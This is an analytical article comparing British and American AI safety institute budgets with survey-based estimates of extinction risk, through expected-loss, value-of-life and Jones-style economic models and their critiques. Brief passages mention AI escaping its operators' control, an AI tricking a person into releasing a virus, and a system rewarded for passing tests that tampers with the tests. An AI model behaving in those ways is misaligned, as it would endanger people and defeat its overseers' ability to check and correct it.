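# Government AI safety budgets compared with officially acknowledged extinction risk

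## The statements, probabilities and budgets being compared

Since 2023, ministers and officials in Britain and the United States have said, in different terms, that advanced artificial intelligence might cause human extinction. Both governments also fund small public bodies that study the danger. The comparison is between a probability of extinction, usually a few percent, and the annual budgets of these two bodies: about £60 million for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and $10 million for its counterpart in the US Department of Commerce.

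The percentages come mostly from researchers and professional forecasters, not from either government, and the budgets pay for work on several risks besides extinction.

### Extinction, the two institutes and alignment research

Extinction from AI means the death of every human being, or "literally everyone on the planet dying", as Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. The usual scenario is loss of control: people hand more and more decisions to AI systems that act on their own and pursue goals their makers did not intend, and nobody can stop them. How such a system would kill people is speculative. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggested to Scripps News that it might trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine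 learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, replied that building such a virus takes so many exact steps that the attempt would more likely fail. Survey questions often combine extinction with "disempowerment", in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. The distinction affects the arithmetic because a calculation based on deaths does not count these survivors.

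AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its staff test the most capable AI models, often before release, to find out whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and whether they might escape their operators' control. The institute also does its own research and funds research elsewhere. It has no legal power to block a release. In its published research plans, DSIT (2025) set aside £66 million for AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the four years after that, to "maintain current operations".

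The US centre does similar work with less money. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. AI companies voluntarily share details of their models with it. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

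Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, a system rewarded whenever a program passes its tests may learn to tamper with the tests instead of repairing the program. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers about Russell's argument in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Of those who answered, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

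Alignment research is a narrower category than AI safety research, which Grace and colleagues defined as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI and not at improving its capabilities. That definition includes policy research. Testing also differs from alignment research, because testers can establish that a model is dangerous without making it safer. An institute's budget is therefore a poor guide to how much public money goes to alignment.

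### Where "a few percent" comes from

The best-known public statement on extinction risk from AI contains no estimate of its probability. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released a single sentence declaring that reducing this risk "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Someone could have signed the statement whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or one in three.

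The numbers come largely from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences. Its methods *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those they contacted. Each respondent who reached the topic answered one of three versions of a question about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first version covered future AI advances in general, with no time limit, and the median answer was 5%. The second covered only cases in which humans could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The third used the general wording but was limited to the next 100 years, and the median was 5%.

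These answers are inconsistent, which is a reason not to rely on any single figure. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability should be no higher than that from all causes, yet the researchers who considered loss of control gave a median twice as high. Grace and colleagues also asked people to divide 100% among possible long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task. Respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the example, a median of 5% and a mean of only 9%.

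The means on the three extinction questions ranged from 14% to 19%, far above the medians, because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Anyone calculating an expected loss must choose between the mean and the median. The median is the middle researcher's answer, while the mean gives every respondent equal weight and, on the general question, makes the expected loss about three times as large.

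The latest edition appeared in September 2026, although the researchers answered it in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift of opinion can double the median, and the rise in the mean is probably the better measure of how much views changed. Views still varied widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* puts the lower quartile at 1% and the upper quartile at 25%. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less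 at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. As the institute explained in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together specialists in various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, there were 169 forecasters. They deliberated in four stages but still disagreed at the end. The Economist's figures, quoted by Digital Watch in *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of the century at 3% for the median AI expert and 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

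In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute returned to the subject with a standing panel and a different question. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the question as being about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population, or about 830 million of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive. Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article gives the median probabilities of this happening by 2100 as 5% among experts and 2.4% among superforecasters. Extinction would be an extreme case of such a catastrophe, so a forecaster's figure for extinction can be no higher and may be much lower. The two groups' estimates were closer than in 2022, when the experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 12% and the superforecasters at 2.1%. The participants and the procedure had changed since then, so the narrower gap does not prove that either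 group changed its mind. When the institute asked its panel to assume rapid progress in AI, both groups roughly doubled their estimates.

| Answers given | Who answered | Event | Period | Median | Mean | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 5% | 16.2% | Grace and colleagues |
| Autumn 2023 | 661 AI researchers | The same, through loss of control | No limit | 10% | 19.4% | Grace and colleagues |
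| Autumn 2023 | 655 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | Grace and colleagues |
| December 2024 | AI researchers, from a sample of 1,580 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 10% | 18.3% | Portfolio |
| June–October 2022 | AI experts | Extinction | To 2100 | 3% | – | Digital Watch |
| June–October 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction | To 2100 | 0.38% | – | Digital Watch |
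| Spring 2026 | AI experts | Death of at least 10% of people | To 2100 | 5% | – | Insider.gr |
| Spring 2026 | Superforecasters | Death of at least 10% of people | To 2100 | 2.4% | – | Insider.gr |

Budgets are annual, but most of these estimates extend to the end of the century or beyond. If the danger were the same every year, a 5% chance over 100 years would come to about 0.05% a year. Some people who work on AI give much higher figures over much shorter periods. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction at more than 10% within a decade. Spread evenly, that is at least 1% a year, or about twenty times the 0.05% figure. An estimate without a time limit, like the 10% median of December 2024, cannot be converted into a yearly figure.

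### Expected loss and the value of a statistical life

Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the value of what would be lost. Governments routinely use it for small dangers. Suppose engineers think there is a 2% chance each year that a driver will run off the road at a certain bend and die. The expected loss is 0.02 deaths a year.

To compare that with the cost of a crash barrier, the council needs to express both in the same unit. The value of a statistical life is the amount a government assigns to preventing one death when it appraises a project. The UK Treasury's counterpart is the value of a prevented fatality. Neither is a price for any particular person. Economists usually estimate these values from what people will pay to avoid a small risk. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay £2 million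 to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life in that group is £2 million.

At that value the expected loss at the bend is £40,000 a year, but how much the council should spend depends on how far a barrier would reduce the risk. A barrier that halved the chance of a death would bring a benefit of £20,000 a year, so it would be worth building at a cost of £12,000 a year but not at £25,000. The council can also calculate the break-even risk reduction, which is the smallest cut in the probability that would justify the cost. For a barrier costing £12,000 a year, it is 0.6 percentage points, from 2% to 1.4%. The benefit of spending one more pound, which economists call the marginal benefit, can be tiny even where the expected loss is large. For example, if a good barrier is already there, a second one behind it may achieve almost nothing.

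The same calculation for AI replaces the engineers' 2% with a survey estimate, the one driver with a whole population, and the barrier with a programme of testing and research. The engineers have crash records to work from, but the people who answered the AI surveys had no comparable records.

### What counts as a budget

Public money passes through several stages, and the figures can differ a good deal from one stage to the next. In the United States, an authorisation is a law that permits a programme and a sum, while an appropriation is the separate law that provides the money. Congress can authorise a programme and then appropriate nothing for it. The outturn, a British term, is what a body actually spent. If a council approves a barrier scheme of up to £200,000, votes £120,000 for it in the annual budget and ends up paying the contractor £105,000, a newspaper could report any of the three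 figures as the cost of the barrier.

The £60 million for AISI is planned spending, and DSIT cautioned that its figures are a guide and will not necessarily match what is actually spent. The $10 million that the Associated Press reported for the US centre is an allocation, so it may also differ from what the centre spent.

### The two positions

Some argue that the gap between acknowledged risk and spending shows that governments which accept a real chance of extinction are spending far too little to prevent it. Others argue that the comparison is unsound, because multiplying a very uncertain probability by an immense loss is not a sound way to set a budget.

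The two sides disagree about whether officials endorsed a probability of extinction as their own government's view or only relayed what some researchers believe. They also disagree about whether two institutes can represent everything a government spends on the problem, since research councils and other agencies may fund alignment work too. The hardest disagreement is over what more money would buy. That depends partly on absorptive capacity, meaning how much new money a field can spend well, given its people, computing power and good projects. The two sides also dispute whether governments pay for protection against other rare disasters in proportion to expected loss, and whether warnings about extinction have influenced these budgets at all.

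## The case that governments spend far too little

### The simple ratio

The simplest argument for larger budgets compares the expected loss from extinction with what the government spends in a year. The expected loss is the country's population multiplied by the value of a statistical life and the probability of extinction. In round numbers for the United States, 340 million people at $10 million each come to $3.4 quadrillion. If the probability of extinction is one percent, the expected loss is $34 trillion, somewhat more than the American economy produces in a year. That is 3.4 million times the US centre's allocation of $10 million.

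Official American values of a statistical life are now higher than $10 million. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. The department adjusts the figure for rising prices and incomes, and has raised it from $9.1 million for 2012.

British values are much lower. In a written answer in Hansard (2002), a transport minister put the benefit of preventing one death at £1.14 million in 2000 prices. The UK government used £1.70 million for road deaths in 2012. At that rate of growth, the value would have reached about £2.6 million by 2025, so £2 million is a cautious round figure. Valuing each of the UK's 69 million people at £2 million gives £138 trillion. One percent of this is £1.38 trillion, or 23,000 times the £60 million planned for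 AISI.

The table uses $14.2 million a life for the United States and £2 million for the UK.

| Probability of extinction | US expected loss | Multiple of $10 million | UK expected loss | Multiple of £60 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $4.8 trillion | 480,000 | £138 billion | 2,300 |
| 1% | $48 trillion | 4.8 million | £1.4 trillion | 23,000 |
| 5% | $241 trillion | 24 million | £6.9 trillion | 115,000 |

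Valuing years of life instead of deaths makes little difference to the British result. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025), the Department of Health and Social Care appraises policies at £70,000 for each year of life in good health, while NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service, generally uses £20,000 to £30,000. Someone with 40 healthy years left would be valued at £2.8 million using the Department's figure and £800,000 using NICE's lower one. Even at £800,000 a person, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss about 9,000 times AISI's budget.

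The American multiple is about 210 times the British one, but the difference in budgets accounts for only a factor of eight. The rest comes from the United States having five times as many people and an official value per life about five times as high. The multiples are therefore a poor guide to which government neglects the danger more.

Spreading a 1% risk evenly over a century brings the annual expected loss down to about $480 billion for the United States and £14 billion for the UK. Those sums are still 48,000 times the US budget and 230 times the UK budget, and they exclude everyone who lives abroad or is not yet born.

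The ratio leaves out how much spending would reduce the probability of extinction, which is critics' main objection. A stronger argument has to estimate that reduction.

### Jones's willingness to pay and the Covid comparison

Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to estimate how much spending is justified in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). If preventing one death is worth $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death for one person is worth $100,000. American GDP per person is about $85,000, so the average American should be willing to give up more than a year's income to eliminate that risk.

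The $100,000 protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more, so Jones spreads the payment over the time before the danger arrives. He suggests that if the danger is 10 to 20 years away, 5% to 10% of income a year could be appropriate. This is the same simple ratio, calculated per person, and it gives the most that people should pay to remove the risk completely.

Jones compares this with what Americans gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic. The disease killed about 1.3 million people in the United States, and he puts the mortality rate at around 0.3%. As people stayed at home and businesses closed, the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. He argues that if a 0.3% risk of death justified that loss, a risk from AI that many experts think is at least as large could justify a similar sacrifice.

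The response to Covid looks cheap if a life is valued at $10 million. Avoiding a 0.3% risk of death is then worth $30,000 per person, while the response, at 4% of GDP, cost only about $3,400 per person. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, Jones calculated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Jones acknowledges. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. Most of the cost was lost output, not government spending. The 0.3% is also the share of people who died despite the precautions. Judging whether the 4% was well spent requires knowing how many more would have died without those precautions. For AI, the corresponding number is how much risk the money would remove.

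### Jones's model

Jones next builds a model in which one person stands for the whole population. This person has income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c*. The danger comes once, at the end of a first period lasting *T* years. The probability of extinction, δ(*x*), falls as spending rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y.

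Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, V is the satisfaction from all of life after the danger has passed, and β is a discount factor that gives the future slightly less weight than the present. Spending more on safety reduces consumption now but raises the chance of living to enjoy V.

At the best level of spending, the last dollar does equal good in either use. Economists call this the first-order condition:

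u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

The left side is the satisfaction lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption. On the right, −δ′(x) is the fall in the probability of extinction that the dollar buys, and βV is the value of surviving. If the right side is larger, the person should spend more. Jones rewrites the condition in terms of *s*, the share of income that goes to reducing the risk:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV / (u′(c) × c).

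The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term is the value of remaining life as a multiple of annual consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is roughly 180 years' worth.

For a rough lower bound, Jones assumes a 1% risk and an elasticity of 0.01, which means doubling all spending would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.993%. The right side is then 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of income. The value of life comes from official practice and the 1% from expert opinion, but Jones has no data for the elasticity and says only that 0.01 seems plausible.

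The full model also needs a rule for how the effect of money fades as spending grows. With the population scaled to one, Jones uses

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

In this formula, δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money could remove, and α sets how quickly money removes that share. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, money can remove half of it, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%, and no amount of money would lower it below 0.5%.

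Jones solves the baseline case with ten years until the danger arrives and finds that the best share is 15.8% of GDP every year. He then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
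| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counted | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Only the last row of these results gives weight to people who are not yet born. Jones's conclusion holds without them because people alive now value their own remaining years so highly. To include later generations, he adds their welfare to V. In the last row, he counts a future population the size of the present one and values each member, who would have a whole life ahead, at twice the value of a 40-year-old.

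Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate ranged from 0% to 99%. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When he raised the upper limit on the initial risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the proportion of simulations in which it was best to spend nothing fell to 13%.

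The zeros come from combinations of low risk and ineffective spending. Jones's approximate test is to multiply three numbers: the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years before the danger arrives, and the value of removing that risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below one, even the first dollar is not worth spending. In the baseline case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It falls below one if spending is a fifth as effective, or if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

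### A problem with the units

The results are inconsistent with Jones's opening $100,000 calculation. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and, in the baseline case, lowers the extinction risk by a third of a percentage point. At the usual value of $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, a quarter of the cost.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones treats spending as a share of ten years' income but measures the value of a life in single years of consumption, so his first-order condition gives benefits ten times too much weight relative to costs. With both in single years, the "10" drops out of his test, the product falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best level of spending in the baseline case is zero. Solving his equations with matching units also gives zero for every other row of the table except the last, which gives about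 5% of GDP a year. At a risk of 1% or 2%, Jones's own assumptions about effectiveness therefore do not justify the spending unless future generations count.

With matching units and the baseline effectiveness, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk over the ten years exceeds about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, the best level of spending is about 8% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is well above the 2.4% threshold, but the survey median of 5% over the next 100 years falls below it because it amounts to only about 0.5% a decade.

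The case for more spending also holds if the first dollars do more good than Jones's formula implies. He sets the effect of money by asking what a full year's GDP, about $30 trillion, would achieve, and his curve makes the first dollar only about 1.4 times as productive as the average dollar of that sum. Most programmes start with their best projects, so the early money is probably more productive than that. At a 1% risk, the first dollar in the baseline case buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the first few billion dollars would pay for themselves if they were two and a half times as effective as the formula implies.

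Jones's rough calculation is more robust than his full results. When the units match, its figure of 1.8% of income becomes about 0.18% a year for ten years. For the United States, that is still more than $50 billion a year, about 5,000 times the US centre's allocation. The result then depends entirely on the elasticity of 0.01, and there is little evidence on what alignment research achieves.

Jones himself identified effectiveness as the weak step. In slides from August 2025, he followed the $100,000 calculation with the remark "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?" He ended with a more modest proposal than 15.8% of GDP, saying that a third of 1%, or $100 billion, was straightforward to justify. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, later reported Jones's bolder view that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, and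 quoted him as saying that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now."

Campaigners have turned these figures into multiples of current spending. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a pseudonymous forum post written with the help of AI, compares Jones's range with an estimate of just over $100 million for worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024. It concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times that amount. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.) The mismatch of units in Jones's range carries over to these multiples, so they are much too high for the risks and effectiveness that Jones assumed.

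Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. They imagine a planner who wants the best for everyone but cannot stop the development of AI that transforms the economy. The planner compares a future in which this AI might destroy humanity with one in which its benefits are certain but society gives up part of its consumption every year forever. The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption a year even if the risk were as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate, which the model represents with probabilities of 0.01. Growiec and Prettner call the present underinvestment "colossal".

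Two of the model's assumptions help make the figure so large. In the baseline scenario, AI raises economic growth to 30% a year, so extinction would destroy a very rich future. The model also assumes that the payment removes the danger completely, so the 10% is what perfect safety would be worth.

### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the American government could justify far more spending under its existing rules. Since the Reagan administration, presidents have required federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations. Shulman and Thornley propose that the government apply the same test to preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters.

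Shulman and Thornley direct part of their argument at longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future. Longtermists often argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would justify policies that voters in a democracy would not accept. If those missing lives are an overwhelming loss, almost any sacrifice by people alive now is worthwhile for a tiny reduction in the risk. They think the interests of living people are enough to justify much higher spending.

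Their calculation begins with the probability of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take estimates for the next 100 years from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Treating these risks as independent gives a combined risk of about 17% over the century, or 1.85% a decade if the danger is constant. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

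Shulman and Thornley then list measures the United States could take, including vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic, a network to look for new pathogens in waste water, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

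In a US population of 330 million, a cut of that size would save an average of 181,500 lives. Valued at $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays all the costs at once and receives the benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the highest rate in the federal guidance they use, the benefit is worth $646 billion today, more than one and a half times the cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive.

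These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic, which would make the benefits over five times the costs. If the government also used its main 2021 value of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits would be more than 20 times the costs. At a much lower value of $100,000 for each year of healthy life, the cautious estimate of the benefit is $412 billion, barely above the cost.

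The weak point is again effectiveness, because Shulman and Thornley do not derive the 0.1 points from evidence about any of the measures. They ask the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds like ours, differing only in what we are uncertain about, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in a thousand. They call this a low bar and say a full defence would take more space than they have. The larger ratios also depend on the 0.5 points, which they offer as their own judgement.

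The argument is stronger for pandemics because there is a historical record. A 2020 estimate put the total cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics of that severity have occurred about once a century. Shulman and Thornley calculate that preventive measures would be worth $32 billion a year if they lowered the annual chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8%. They expect the pandemic measures they propose to cost less. AI has no such record, and the chapter does not give the share of the 0.1-point reduction that would come from AI work.

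Shulman and Thornley also allow only a small part of their total, up to $10 billion over the decade, for AI safety and governance. Most of the rest goes to pandemic measures. The AI share is at most $1 billion a year, which is far below every figure in Jones's table but 100 times the US centre's allocation. A critic who rejects spending several percent of GDP could still accept an increase of this size.

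Shulman and Thornley argue that the first money spent is likely to be the most useful, because each new measure has less risk left to reduce. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of starting to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, for a combined risk of 1%. Safer laboratory practice that halves the first chance would remove half a percentage point. Early detection that halves the second would also remove half a point on its own, but only a quarter of a point if the laboratories had already improved. Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending on catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year and infer that cheap, effective measures remain. Low spending alone does not prove that, since a field can also be small because nobody knows what would work.

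The rules they cite govern regulations, and Congress does not set budgets by the same test. The British rules give the argument even less support. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) refused to endorse fixed thresholds for the ratio of benefits to costs and stated that the Treasury does not simply rank projects with different objectives by that ratio. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), officials who use a standard price should also review the studies behind it, because the original context may have been very different. UK government guidance says the value of a prevented fatality applies to small changes in the risk of death, so using it for the death of a whole population is contentious.

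Governments that count only their own citizens ignore most of the people their spending protects. This also makes the same protection worth less to Britain than to the United States. Reducing the worldwide risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 38,000 British lives on average. At £2 million each, those lives are worth £77 billion before discounting. The American figure before discounting is $1.27 trillion, even at the low value of $7 million a life. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the worldwide risk by the same amount. On their cautious assumptions, it would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could justify it by sharing the cost.

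## The case that expected loss is the wrong yardstick

Critics of the simple ratio can agree that extinction would be an immense loss and still deny that the ratio shows how much a government should spend. Their strongest argument is that a budget should depend on how much the money would reduce the danger. They also point out that governments can act through law, so a small budget is weak evidence of neglect. Doubts about the probabilities make the ratio smaller or less certain but leave it far above one. Every country gains from AI safety, which mostly explains why each might spend too little.

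### What the next pound achieves

Suppose a country faces two dangers, each with a 1% chance a year of killing 1,000 people. One is a dam with a weak spillway, and the other is a meteorite too small to detect in time. At £2 million a life, the expected loss from each is £20 million a year. Strengthening the spillway costs £1 million a year and halves the chance of a collapse, which is worth £10 million a year. No spending can reduce the risk from the meteorite, so the right budget for it is zero. The ratio of expected loss to spending makes the meteorite look neglected, even though both budgets are right.

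In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), the economists Martin and Pindyck distinguish what people would pay to remove a danger from what removing it would cost. They suggest splitting a danger into parts. For example, a government might be able to remove 20% of a risk at one price and another 30% at a higher price, while nobody can remove the remaining half. The government should compare the costs and benefits of removing each part it can. Nobody knows how large those parts are for AI.

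A result from computer security gives a rough upper limit. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that under broad assumptions the best investment in protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, and is often far less. A simple case shows where the 37% comes from. Let L be the expected loss if nobody spends anything, and suppose that spending z lowers it to Le^(−az), where a measures how effective the money is. The aim is to minimise the remaining loss plus the spending:

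Le^(−az) + z.

At the best budget, the last pound reduces the expected loss by exactly one pound, so aLe^(−az) = 1. Solving for z and dividing by L gives the best budget as a share of the expected loss:

z / L = ln(aL) / (aL).

Here aL is the benefit of the first pound. If that benefit is £1 or less, the best budget is zero. If it is about £2.72, the share reaches its maximum of 37%. If it is £100, the share falls to 4.6%, because a little money removes most of the danger.

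For the UK, a 1% risk spread over a century means an expected loss of about £14 billion a year, so the limit would be about £5 billion. The best budget could be anywhere between zero and that figure, a range that includes AISI's £60 million. The limit assumes that returns diminish from the first pound. If a programme achieves nothing until it reaches some minimum size, the best budget could exceed the limit.

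Supporters of higher spending can reply that the larger the expected loss, the less a project has to reduce the risk to justify its cost. With an expected loss of £14 billion a year, spending £1 million is worthwhile if it removes more than one 14,000th of that year's risk. Anyone who wants a budget near zero has to believe that spending would do almost nothing to reduce the risk. If nobody knows how much it would help, research to find out may be worth funding, just as the country in the example might fund a small study of better telescopes.

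These replies support some spending, but they do not show that the ratio of expected loss to budget is a good guide to how much. A ratio of 23,000 is not evidence that the budget should be 23,000 times as large, or even twice as large.

### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

Calculating the ratio also requires a probability of extinction. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no existing estimate is reliable enough to base policy on. They think a government that acts on an estimate must be able to explain to the public where it came from, especially if the policy is costly or limits people's freedom.

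One way to justify a probability is to count similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer chooses, but that is good enough to set a premium. For AI, proposed reference classes include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

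A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid destroying civilisation without having seen it happen, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable theory for AI, where the outcome depends on technical progress and governance.

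That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1% or more, and another quarter put it close to zero.

A good track record would not settle who is right, because a forecaster could have an excellent one and still say 1% when the true probability is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a figure below 1%. Their forecasts differ only on very rare events, and by less than one percentage point. Showing reliably that the first is better would take around 100 million forecasts with one common scoring method and around a trillion with another.

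Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk tend to be too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty on forecasters who assign zero probability to an event that then happens, which gives anyone who is unsure a reason to choose a higher number.

Forecasters reply that an official who calls a risk "negligible" has still made a forecast, but one that is harder to check than a number. Numbers can also show how opinion responds to evidence. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. But wars have many precedents, and that forecast could be checked within months, so the example is weak evidence of anyone's skill at predicting extinction.

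A reader gave a better reply in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, arguing that uncertainty applies in both directions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is tiny. Suppose an official thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is 1%. The average is about 0.1%, which still gives the UK an expected loss of £138 billion. The expected loss would equal AISI's £60 million only if the probability were about one in 2.3 million. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that the official's 10% is also a guess, but anyone using the ratio to defend current budgets would have to be nearly certain that the risk is tiny.

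Their argument is strongest against costly restrictions, such as a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. They also warn that taking a 1% risk at face value would lead governments to increase spending by orders of magnitude, but they want governments to adopt policies that do good even if extinction risk is negligible. Testing whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack could meet that standard.

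A second reader objected that forecasters do not specify what precautions their estimates include, a problem that better forecasting alone would not solve. For an asteroid, one can estimate the chance of a collision if nobody intervenes, and then how much a deflection mission would lower it. For climate change, one can estimate emissions without any climate policy. For AI, there is no clear case without precautions, because companies already work on making their systems controllable to meet customers' demand for products that follow instructions. A researcher who answered 5% might have assumed far more safety work than exists today, or far less. Even if that 5% were exactly right, it would not show how much the risk would fall if a government spent more.

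### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

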